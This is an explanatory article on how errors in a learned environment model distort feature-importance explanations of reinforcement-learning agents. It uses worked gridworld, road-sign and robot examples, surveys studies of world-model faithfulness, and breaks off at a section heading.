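# How errors in a learned environment model affect feature-importance explanations in reinforcement learning

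## Learned environment models and feature-importance values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect reward from its environment. A model-based agent also has a model of the environment, which is a function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. A model fitted to data is called a learned model, or world model. Its predictions differ from what the real environment does, and this difference is called the model error.

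Feature-importance methods explain an agent by describing its situation as a list of features, such as a position, a speed or a pressure reading. They give each feature an importance value, a number for how much that feature matters to the agent's action, its return or its predicted return. Many of these methods use a learned model in the calculation, so model error can affect the explanation. Depending on the formula, the same inaccurate model can make one importance value badly wrong without affecting another.

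### The decision problem

Researchers usually write the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones scaled down:

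$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value function $v^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect on average from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) uses a gridworld small enough to work through by hand. It has two columns ($x = 1, 2$) and two rows ($y = 1, 2$), and going North from the top row reaches the goal and ends the episode. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal adds 10, and $\gamma = 1$. The best policy is to go North everywhere. Under this policy, a top square has value $-1 + 10 = 9$ and a bottom square has value $-1 + 9 = 8$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value of a bottom square would fall to $-1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 7.1$.

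### Learning a model and using it

An agent's experience arrives as transitions: a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. Fitting a model to them is essentially supervised learning, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain. With few states, counting is enough:

$$\hat p(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''} n(s,a,s'')}$$

Here $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times that action $a$ in state $s$ led to $s'$. If the agent went North 20 times from some square and moved up 18 times, the model puts the chance of moving up at 0.9. A table of counts grows exponentially with the number of features, so larger problems call for a neural network or some other function that generalises between similar states. (The term "world model" has spread well beyond this. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, cover video generators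 and general-purpose simulators as well as the narrower transition-and-reward predictor meant here.)

A rollout is a sequence of predictions produced by feeding a model's predictions back into it, step by step. Agents can use rollouts to plan, trying out possible actions in the model before taking one in the environment. The short history of the field in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes PlaNet, which plans from images with a compact learned model, and MuZero, which combines a learned model with search.

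Another use is to train the policy on simulated data, an idea that goes back to the Dyna algorithm of the early 1990s. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fitted a world model to recorded play of the video game Minecraft, then improved the policy by reinforcement learning entirely inside that model. Their agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the real game.

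A model can also be used to explain an agent after training. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a simulation model to simulate the likely future after a given action, without retraining. The agent need not have used a model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) explains model-free agents, which learn a policy or value function directly from experience, by fitting a structural causal model alongside them. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term.

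In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) fitted a causal model to 150,000 samples of an already trained policy's behaviour in a simulated lunar lander. For a task adapted from the strategy game StarCraft II, they used one model both to train the policy and to explain it. They argue that sharing the model makes explanations more faithful to the agent. This seems partly right, because a shared model's errors also shaped the policy, but they are still errors about the environment. Errors in a model fitted afterwards affect only the explanation, because the model played no part in training the agent.

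### Saliency

There is no agreed way to classify explanation methods; Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and proposed a new taxonomy for them. For tracing model error it is most useful to sort importance values by formula, and saliency has the simplest one. It measures how strongly an output responds to a small change in one feature. The gradient version for a policy is

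$$g_j(s) = \left| \frac{\partial \pi(s)}{\partial s_j} \right|$$

and the perturbation version replaces the derivative with a finite change, $|\pi(s + \delta e_j) - \pi(s)| / \delta$, where $e_j$ picks out feature $j$. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, used the gradient version, averaged over sampled states, on an agent that controls industrial air compressors. Together with their other tests, it pointed to system pressure and the demand forecast as the dominant inputs.

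When the output is the policy's action and the state is a real one, saliency does not use the learned model, because the calculation needs only the policy and the state. A poor model may have led to a poor policy during training, but the saliency value still describes that policy correctly.

A learned environment model can affect importance values through the states they are averaged over or through the output being explained. When the states come from model rollouts, the average depends on which states the model predicts. Explaining a predicted return can expose the values to model error more directly. Suppose the predicted return for a fixed action is $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma v(\hat f(s,a))$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat f$ is the predicted next state. Its derivative with respect to feature $s_j$ contains $\partial \hat f / \partial s_j$, so an error in that slope makes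 the importance value wrong even where the predicted next state is accurate.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes importance from the model alone, as the average of $|\partial s' / \partial s_i|$ under the learned dynamics. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pole's angle received the top score of 1.00, which fits the physics. The baseline gave every feature equal importance, which makes it a weak comparison. Because the policy does not appear in the derivative, the score measures what the modelled dynamics depend on, which may differ from what the agent responds to.

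By contrast, *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) slightly alters the observed states given to a value function that an agent learned without a model. It argues that the value function contains an implicit world model. This method has no separate transition model that could be wrong, but the value function can still predict badly.

### Counterfactual importance

Saliency changes one feature and holds the others still. In many environments that is unrealistic, because features influence each other. Counterfactual importance is the change in the agent's action or value once the effects on the other variables have been followed through. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, define it for actions as

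$$w_i = \frac{\left| A_{s_i \to s_i + \delta} - a \right|}{\delta}$$

where $a$ is the action the agent took and $A_{s_i \to s_i + \delta}$ is the action it would have taken after an intervention on feature $i$. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the mechanisms of the other variables in place.

Their main example is an agent that irrigates crops. Humidity $H$ affects the irrigation decision $I$ both directly and through crop weight $C$. Suppose the policy is $I = \alpha H + \beta C$ and crop weight follows $C = \kappa H + U$, where $U$ is noise. Saliency for humidity is then $|\alpha|$. Counterfactual importance is $|\alpha + \beta\kappa|$, which depends on the environment model because $\kappa$ is a property of the environment and must be estimated from data.

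So the learned model supplies every link between features. Wang and colleagues take the causal diagram as given and fit the equations to the agent's recorded trajectories. They fit the equation for the action from the same data, so even the policy in the calculation is a fitted copy. A small change in a feature often leaves a discrete action unchanged, in which case the formula above gives zero, so they also define a version for the action-value function, the expected return after a given action.

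### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For explanations, the players are features. A characteristic function $v(C)$ gives the quantity being explained when only the features in the subset $C$ are available, and the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other features:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

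$F$ is the set of all features. With two features there are only two subsets to consider, each with weight ½.

In the gridworld, take the predicted return of going North from the bottom-left square, $x = 1, y = 1$. Beechey and colleagues treat the four squares as equally likely and average over those that fit the available features. Now add an invented model error. The learned model is correct everywhere except in the bottom-right square, where it gives North only a 50% chance of moving the agent. Two attempts are then needed on average, and the predicted return from that square drops from 8 to $-2 + 9 = 7$. Keeping the squares equally likely gives these values of $v$:

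| Available features | True dynamics | Faulty learned model |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| $x$ only | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| $y$ only | 8 | 7.5 |
| $x$ and $y$ | 8 | 8 |

With the true dynamics, $\phi_y = \tfrac12[(8 - 8.5) + (8 - 8.5)] = -0.5$ and $\phi_x = 0$. With the faulty model, $\phi_y = \tfrac12[(7.5 - 8.25) + (8 - 8.5)] = -0.625$ and $\phi_x = \tfrac12[(8.5 - 8.25) + (8 - 7.5)] = 0.375$. The faulty model makes the column number appear to matter, even though its prediction for the square being explained is exactly right. Its error is in a different square and changes the averages used to calculate $\phi_x$ and $\phi_y$.

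These values explain a prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates predictions from two other targets of explanation, behaviour and outcomes. It also compares two ways of averaging over missing features. The conditional approach uses only states that fit the available features, and it can give credit to a feature the policy ignores if that feature is correlated with one the policy uses. The marginal approach fills in missing features as if they were independent of the rest. It gives an ignored feature zero credit, but it can create states that never occur, for which neither a policy nor a learned model has data. Under either approach, if the states come from the learned model's rollouts instead of recorded experience, the model also determines how much weight each state gets in the average.

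Some experimental evidence shows that errors in the inputs to a Shapley calculation make its results less accurate. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) trained neural networks to estimate characteristic functions and Shapley values in a code-breaking game with 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, but those that relied on approximate inputs were less accurate than those that received exact ones. The upstream error was in the characteristic function rather than in a model of the environment, so the result is analogous but does not directly test the effect of model errors.

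### Sobol indices

Variance-based importance, usually in the form of Sobol indices, asks how much of the variation in an output comes from each feature. For an output $Y$ and features $X_j$, the first-order index is

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X_j)\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The total index adds every interaction that involves feature $j$. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) uses a low total index to identify unimportant features, since a feature with a first-order index of zero may still have an effect in combination with others. The standard decomposition assumes that the inputs vary independently, but state features often do not.

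The output being explained can be the policy's action. *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence* (2026) applied Sobol indices to a policy that adjusts a coefficient in a fluid simulation, and found that the large-scale structures of the flow contributed most. In this case, as with saliency, a learned model affects the importance values only if it supplies the states over which the features vary.

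If the output is a predicted return, the learned model affects it at every state the analysis samples. In the gridworld with true dynamics, the row explains all the variance (Sobol indices $S_y = 1$, $S_x = 0$). The faulty model gives $S_y \approx 0.82$ and $S_x \approx 0.09$, with the remaining 0.09 due to interaction, so the column's total index rises from 0 to about 0.18. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates a theorem that connects Sobol indices to Shapley values with variance as the payoff. The Sobol indices here describe a distribution of states, while the Shapley values above describe one square.

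### Where model error comes from

The most familiar cause of model error is too little data. If an action succeeds 90% of the time, two tries will produce exactly one success 18% of the time, and the counting formula will then estimate the success probability as 0.5. Moerland and colleagues call uncertainty from limited data epistemic uncertainty. It shrinks with more data, whereas randomness in the environment does not.

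The problem is worse for states the agent never visited, where the counting formula divides by zero and a neural network extrapolates. The gaps are also systematic, because the agent's policy determines where the data come from. In the StarCraft task, Yu and colleagues found that their model had no link from the number of workers to the amount of money, although more workers earn more money. They attributed this to too little exploration of building workers. An importance value from that model would miss the workers' effect on income, and a reader could not tell from the value whether the workers had no influence or the model lacked data.

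More data will not fix a model with the wrong structure. Moerland and colleagues point out that a deterministic network trained on squared error learns the average of the possible next states. If a robot slides left or right off an obstacle with equal probability, the network predicts that it stays in the middle, which never happens. A model can also allow too many dependencies. When Yu and colleagues let every variable depend on every other, the explanations included spurious links, such as the number of supply depots increasing simply because time passes.

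When a variable is hidden, two different situations can look identical to the agent. The model then blends them, and the hidden variable's effect can be attributed to an observed feature that correlates with it. Including earlier observations helps when they contain the missing information.

Finally, the environment may change after data collection. Moerland and colleagues illustrate this with a network fitted to 150 points from the old dynamics and 50 from the new, which has trouble adapting because the old points still influence the fit. Importance values from such a model describe a mixture of the old and new environments, although the agent now acts only in the new one.

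## Deciding what the importance values should describe

A model error can make an importance value wrong for one question but leave it correct for another. In the gridworld, the importance of the column number $x$ was 0.375 under the faulty model and 0 under the true dynamics. The value of 0.375 correctly describes the faulty model's predictions, but not the returns the agent would actually collect. It also doesn't explain why the agent goes North, because the policy goes North from every square.

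Before computing importance values, someone has to decide whether they should describe what drives the agent's choices, what the agent's model implies, or what affects results in the real environment.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey and colleagues' framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), gives each of these its own characteristic function. All three functions use $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$, the probability that an agent following policy $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given that the features in $C$ have the same values as in $s$. This probability reflects how often the agent visits each state.

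For behaviour, the quantity to explain is the probability of choosing action $a$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

For outcomes, it is the expected return when the agent knows only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is a policy that uses the averaged probabilities $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ whenever the agent is in $s$, and follows $\pi$ everywhere else. For predictions, it is an estimate $\hat v^\pi$ of the return, made by the agent or by an observer:

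$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

The behaviour formula contains no transition function, so the real dynamics affect it only through the states the agent visits. The outcome formula depends on those visits and also on the real transitions and rewards, because it measures what happens when the agent acts on less information. The prediction formula depends on the visits and the estimate. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, and if a learned model produced it, the model's errors are part of what the values explain.

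Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that reads road signs giving the direction and distance to its destination. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the vehicle turns right. The sign at the next junction points left and shows 2 miles, and the vehicle turns left and arrives. With the same rewards as in the gridworld, the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to an equally short route.

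At the first junction, direction and distance each get a behaviour value of 0.25 for turning right. Either feature alone determines the turn, and without both the averaged policy turns right half the time, so they split the remaining 0.5 equally. Their outcome values are 0 because both turns return 8. Their prediction values are $-0.25$ each because the average prediction over the two junctions is 8.5 and either feature shows that the vehicle is at the more distant one.

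Now add an invented model error. The learned model makes the left-hand route two moves too long, so it predicts a return of 6 for that route. With neither feature available, the vehicle turns left half the time, and the expected return in the model is 7 instead of 8. Each outcome value becomes $\tfrac12[(8-7)+(8-8)] = 0.5$. The behaviour and prediction values stay the same, because the vehicle never actually turns left there and the model is right about the route it does take. In the gridworld, the faulty model has the opposite effect:

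| What the value describes | Road sign, true dynamics | Road sign, faulty model | Gridworld $x$, true dynamics | Gridworld $x$, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |

Outcome values are probably the most vulnerable to model error in practice. They depend on what follows from actions the agent normally avoids, and a model fitted to the agent's own experience has the least data about those actions. Outcome values can also be calculated without a learned model, by running the agent in the real environment with some features withheld. Beechey and colleagues estimated outcomes from simulated games of Minesweeper, a puzzle game with about 175,000 states. Such trials may be slow or dangerous with a physical machine.

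Behaviour values need some modelling too. In a large problem, nobody can list how often the agent visits every state, so these probabilities have to be estimated from data. Beechey and colleagues suggest learning them from the replay buffer, the store of past experience that many agents train on. A buffer often contains experience from earlier versions of the policy, so the probabilities may partly describe those versions instead of the current one.

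Averaging over states causes a different problem. Beechey and colleagues prove that any feature's behaviour values and prediction values each average to exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. A global ranking therefore needs absolute values or a different weighting. The result also provides a rough check on visit probabilities that come from a learned model. If the average over states the agent actually visited is clearly not zero, the probabilities used in the formula are wrong.

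Even with a perfect model, people can mistake one kind of value for another. In noughts and crosses, a perfect agent always draws against an opponent that never errs. Every prediction value is then zero, because no square helps to predict a return that never varies. But Beechey and colleagues found large outcome values for the opponent's two marked squares, which indicate where the agent should block. Several earlier studies applied Shapley values to a value function to explain an agent, but obtained prediction values.

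### When the action and the return depend on different features

Wang and colleagues give an even simpler case, a task that lasts one step. The state has two features, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and these and the action $a$ all lie between $-1$ and 1. The reward is

$$R = 100 \times S_2 + a \times S_1$$

The agent cannot influence the first term, so its best policy is to choose $-1$ when $S_1$ is negative and 1 otherwise. $S_2$ therefore never affects the action, although it accounts for nearly all of the reward.

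Suppose $S_1 = -0.02$, $S_2 = 0.5$, and neither feature affects the other. Raising $S_1$ by $\delta = 0.1$ to 0.08 flips the action from $-1$ to 1, so the action-based importance of $S_1$ is $2/0.1 = 20$. Raising $S_2$ by 0.1 instead leaves the action unchanged, so its importance is 0. Value-based importance uses the change in expected return rather than the change in action. The expected return is initially $50 + 0.02 = 50.02$. Raising $S_1$ increases it to 50.08, for an importance of 0.6, while raising $S_2$ increases it to 60.02, for an importance of 100.

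The action-based and value-based rankings are both correct. Wang and colleagues recommend action-based importance by default, with value-based importance as a supplement, because a feature can change the return by the same amount whatever the agent does. In their irrigation task, for example, pests reduce the crop yield but don't affect how much water the agent should use.

Model error makes the distinction more important. As an invented variation, suppose the agent trained in a model with the wrong sign on the second term, $\hat R = 100 \times S_2 - a \times S_1$. The predicted reward is never off by more than 2, on a scale from about $-100$ to 100, so the error would barely show in an overall accuracy score. But the agent picks the wrong action for every nonzero value of $S_1$. At the state above, the action-based values are still 20 and 0 and the value-based ones are still 0.6 and 100,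 because both formulas take absolute values.

The outcome values do reveal the problem. Suppose both features are uniformly distributed over their range, and take $S_1 = S_2 = 0.5$. The agent chooses $-1$ and actually receives 49.5. Without $S_1$, it would choose $-1$ or 1 with equal probability and receive 50 on average. The real outcome value of $S_1$ is therefore $-0.5$, whereas the faulty model gives $+0.5$. $S_1$ does drive this agent's choices, but observing it doesn't help the agent.

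### The agent's model or the real environment

There is a good argument for explaining such an agent with its own faulty model. The agent chose $-1$ because its model predicted more reward for $-1$. A corrected model would predict less reward for that action, so the choice would look senseless.

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, make a similar case for agents that learn action values without an explicit model. During training they also record a "belief map" $H_{s,a}$, the expected discounted number of later visits to each combination of state and action. Multiplying the map by the rewards recovers the action value:

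$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} H_{s,a}(s',a')\,R(s',a')$$

In blackjack, Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. The weaker agent's map of expected outcomes gave too much weight to going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating the agent's play shows what will happen, but not what the agent learned to expect during training. Yau and colleagues also prove that nobody can, in general, reconstruct these expectations from the action values afterwards, because two different futures can have the same value. The map matches the action values exactly for tables that start at zero, but not for deep networks.

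An agent's policy may implicitly contain a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can achieve long-horizon goals, its policy alone determines an approximation of the environment's transition function, with bounded error. The proof may not extend to agents that optimise only immediate results.

Users seldom want only to understand the agent. They usually go on to change something, such as a speed limit or the position of an obstacle, and the effect of that change depends on the real environment.

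*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) compares the marginal and conditional ways of filling in missing features in supervised learning and concludes that the right choice depends on the use. For loan applicants, setting the features with the largest marginal values to their averages reduced the predicted risk of default much faster than doing the same with conditional values, so marginal values are more useful to someone who needs that model's approval. In a search for the genes behind a simulated drug response, conditional values recovered more of the 40 true genes among 1,000 because they spread credit across correlated genes. The parallel with reinforcement learning is incomplete because both kinds of value explain the output of the fitted model, and switching between them would not correct a wrong model of an environment.

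An action that lowers predicted risk may also leave the actual risk unchanged. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) studies algorithmic recourse, which is advice to people on how to get a better decision from a model. It shows that the advice may change the prediction without improving the outcome being predicted. For example, adding certain keywords to a CV does not make an applicant more capable. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), existing methods still typically optimise only the prediction. A loan applicant who follows such advice at least gets the loan, because the bank's model makes the decision. An agent's environment model does not decide what happens after the agent acts, so the objection to optimising only the prediction is stronger in reinforcement learning.

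A hypothetical robot illustrates both arguments. It has to stop at a line on the floor by cutting its motor and sliding. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ and gravity rounded to 10 m/s², it slides $v^2/(20\mu)$ metres from speed $v$. The real coefficient is 0.2, which gives $v^2/4$. In the robot's learned model, it is 0.5, which gives $v^2/10$. Because the robot trained in the model, it cuts its motor $v^2/10$ metres before the line. At 2 m/s that is 0.4 m, but the robot needs 1 m to stop, so it overshoots by 0.6 m.

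The importance of speed, measured as a slope at 2 m/s, depends on what it is supposed to describe:

- For the robot's behaviour, the distance at which it cuts the motor grows by 0.4 m for each extra metre per second. This is true whatever the real friction is.
- For the model's predicted overshoot, the importance of speed is 0, because the model predicts a perfect stop at every speed.
- The real overshoot is $0.15v^2$, which grows by 0.6 m for each extra metre per second.

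An engineer who asks why the robot cuts its motor so late needs the robot's own model, because cutting it at 0.4 m makes sense only with the model's exaggerated friction. An operator who wants to prevent the overshoot needs the real friction. If the operator relied on the model's importance value of 0, they would conclude that a lower speed limit is useless, although slowing to 1 m/s would cut the overshoot from 0.6 m to 0.15 m.

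Yu and colleagues' argument for sharing one model between training and explanation is therefore good for the engineer's purpose but not for the operator's. Even for the engineer, it assumes that the policy fits the model. If training stopped early or included real experience, the model will not explain every choice the policy makes. It seems best to compute both values where possible, since the gap between 0 and 0.6 shows that the model represents stopping incorrectly.

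Labelling the values clearly will help, but perhaps not enough. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit model. When an explanation lacked what participants wanted to know, they often filled the gap with plausible assumptions without noticing. Additional explanations, in a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct this. In a further study of 316 people, participants recognised unsupported conclusions more often when the chatbot first said what the current explanation could not show and then supplied a suitable one.

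### Testing world-model explanations on users

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations drawn from an agent's own model. These explanations are pictures rather than importance values, but they raise the same question of whose version of the world to show.

The agent was a modified DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, $\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$, to its usual forward one, $\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and trained it on the same experience in reversed order. When a user would have preferred a different action, the forward model predicts where that action would lead. The reverse model then generates an earlier state to show what the world should have looked like for the agent to take that action. The reverse model's formula doesn't guarantee that the policy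 would choose that action in the generated state, but running the policy on that state would be a simple way to check.

The study had 70 participants, 37 of whom saw the generated pictures. Everyone watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a two-dimensional game. The game used odd ingredients such as lava so that common sense would not help. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agents to a kitchen that never varied, then changed it. Participants also saw four snapshots from each video. To identify what had changed, they chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

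| Change to the environment | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower mental workload, and took about the same time. The gains in accuracy are large, but the task was to find a fault in the environment, not to predict the agent's behavior or repair anything.

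The agents' models were in one sense wrong, because they described the kitchen as it was before the change. This mismatch made the pictures useful, because participants could compare what the models had learned with the real kitchen. This supports explaining an agent with its own outdated model, provided that users can also see the real situation.

A model that had learned the original kitchen badly might have left the cow out of a picture or drawn a stove in the wrong place. Participants would then have seen a difference between picture and snapshot and could easily have blamed the wrong object. Singh and colleagues did not vary the accuracy of the models, so their results cannot show how often this would happen. They warn that the reverse model is only as good as the training of the agent and its forward model, and that world models tend to forget dynamics that matter little to the policy.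 The low score for the non-essential object is consistent with such forgetting, but that scenario was also by far the hardest for the group without pictures.

The closest evidence on what people learn from partly wrong explanations comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants predicted a simulated classifier's decisions from highlighted sections of a graph. The highlighting overlapped the relevant section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but accuracy did not drop further between 70% and 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If that carries over to world models, satisfaction and trust scores like those in Singh and colleagues'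 study would be a poor way to detect a faulty model.

### What each question needs

The table below matches common questions about an agent to the model or data that can answer them.

| Question | Model or data to use | Does an error in the environment model matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Which features does the policy respond to? | The policy and real states; for Shapley values, also the current policy's visit frequencies | Only if the model supplies the states or visit frequencies |
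| How would the action change once a feature's effects on other features are included? | The policy and a causal model of the real environment | Yes, if it affects the links between features |
| Why did training favour this action? | The model the agent trained in, errors included | No, the errors are part of the answer |
| Which features change the predicted return? | The agent's own model or value function, and real visit frequencies | Only if users take the prediction for the real return |
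| Which features affect the real return through the agent's choices? | Real trials with features withheld, or a model that is accurate for actions the agent rarely takes | Yes |
| What change to the environment would improve results? | Real trials of that change, or a causal model tested on similar changes | Yes |

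## Finding the model errors that matter

Answering questions about real returns, or about changes to the environment, requires a model that is accurate where errors would change the answer. Most tests of a model measure how far its predictions are from what happened. But importance values depend more directly on how the predictions change when a feature or an action changes, and a model can do well on these tests while getting those changes wrong.

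### One-step error on held-out data

The simplest test uses recorded episodes that played no part in fitting the model. For each of $N$ transitions, the model predicts the next state from the recorded state and action. The average error for feature $j$ is

$$e_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat f_j(s_i,a_i) - s'_{i,j}\right|$$

where $\hat f_j$ is the predicted next value of the feature and $s'_{i,j}$ is the recorded one. A small $e_j$ means little by itself. If a feature barely moves between steps, a "persistence" forecast, which predicts no change at all, also has a small error, so it makes a useful baseline. Testers should hold out whole episodes, because neighbouring steps are so similar that a model can do well on one by memorising the next. If the environment is random, even the true dynamics have some error on this measure, and it is better to compare predicted and observed frequencies.

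A bigger weakness is that held-out data usually come from the same policy as the training data. In the gridworld, an agent that starts in the bottom-left square and always goes North never visits the one square the faulty model gets wrong. The model makes no errors on that agent's episodes, but the importance it produces for the column number is still wrong. The test data should cover every kind of state that the importance formula averages over, including states the agent rarely reaches.

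### Error over rollouts

An importance value for a predicted return depends on a chain of predictions, and errors usually grow along the chain. You can test this by starting the model from a recorded state, feeding it the recorded actions, and comparing its prediction after $H$ steps with the state the environment reached.

The comparison is harder for a latent world model, which does not predict positions and speeds directly. Its encoder compresses observations, such as camera images, into a list of numbers called a latent state, and its dynamics model predicts the next latent state. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) calls such a model faithful if it meets two conditions. First, the predicted latent state must match the one the encoder produces after the environment takes the step. Second, different environment states must have different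 latent states, so that the model does not lose information.

They measure the first condition with latent rollout consistency (LRC):

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the latent state predicted after $H$ steps without new observations, and $z_H$ is the one encoded from the real observations up to that step. $R^2$ is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of $z_H$ across episodes. A score of 100% is perfect, and 0% is no better than always predicting the average. A high score is not enough, because latent states can be easy to predict when the encoder discards most of the state. For the second condition, they trained small networks called probes to read positions and velocities from the latent states.

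The study covered DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. TD-MPC2 learns latent dynamics together with reward and value predictions, while LeWM learns only to predict latent states, and planning comes after training. The tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up the pole in CartPole and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. Each model trained on either true states or images, with four random seeds per combination. The test set for each task had 1,000 episodes with random actions.

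High reward did not imply faithful dynamics, as some of the CartPole results show:

| Model and input | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocities | 94.4% | 195 |

With an image and velocities as input, TD-MPC2 got nearly as much reward as with the true state, although its rollouts were almost useless after 30 steps. With the same input, LeWM had good rollouts but poor reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute this to the swing-up taking much longer than 30 steps.

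When TD-MPC2 planned with its dynamics model alone, without its reward, value and policy networks, versions with high LRC did as well as before. The image-based versions for the pendulum and CartPole, whose LRC was near zero, did far worse, so the removed networks must have been compensating for bad dynamics. In a TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks, reward and LRC were uncorrelated across tasks ($\rho = -0.11$).

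When each model's own controller chose the actions, LRC was equal to or lower than with random actions in every case except image-based LeWM on the arm task. The low scores are therefore probably not due to random actions leading to states the agents rarely see. The evidence that the image-based agents do not solve their tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully is good, but the abstract makes this claim about all the models, which seems too strong given LeWM's 99.9% with the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples from simple, deterministic tasks and do not claim that every latent model fails in this way.

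An agent's success is weak evidence that its model is accurate enough to compute importance values. The agent can earn a high reward with networks that bypass the learned dynamics, but importance values computed from rollouts depend on those dynamics.

### Error by feature and region

An average over features can hide a large error in one of them. In most conditions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's probes decoded positions with an error of 0–7% and velocities with an error of 3–22%, relative to probes trained on shuffled data. The velocity error was consistently larger for models trained on images, and it was about 130% for models that received only a single image, which doesn't show motion. Supplying the true velocities reduced that error to 1–2%. It also raised the 10-step LRC of TD-MPC2 with three images from 29.6% to 80.8%, still below the 97.4% it reached with the true state.

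The errors also varied by region. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider divided the CartPole states into bins by position and velocity and found the largest errors at high speeds. Importance values computed from an image-based model therefore deserve much less trust for pole speed when the pole is swinging fast than for cart position near rest. The error is unknown in any bin without test data.

Information about some features can fade during a rollout. Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, used a probe to detect obstacles in the latent states of a simulated car's world model. The probe's AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.85 on states that included current observations, but on imagined states it fell steadily, to 0.71 after 15 steps. An importance value for the obstacle based on the end of such a rollout would probably be too low. However, this result comes from a single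 training run, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider caution that probes can fail on imagined states simply because these differ from the states the probes were trained on.

### Error in the response to an intervention

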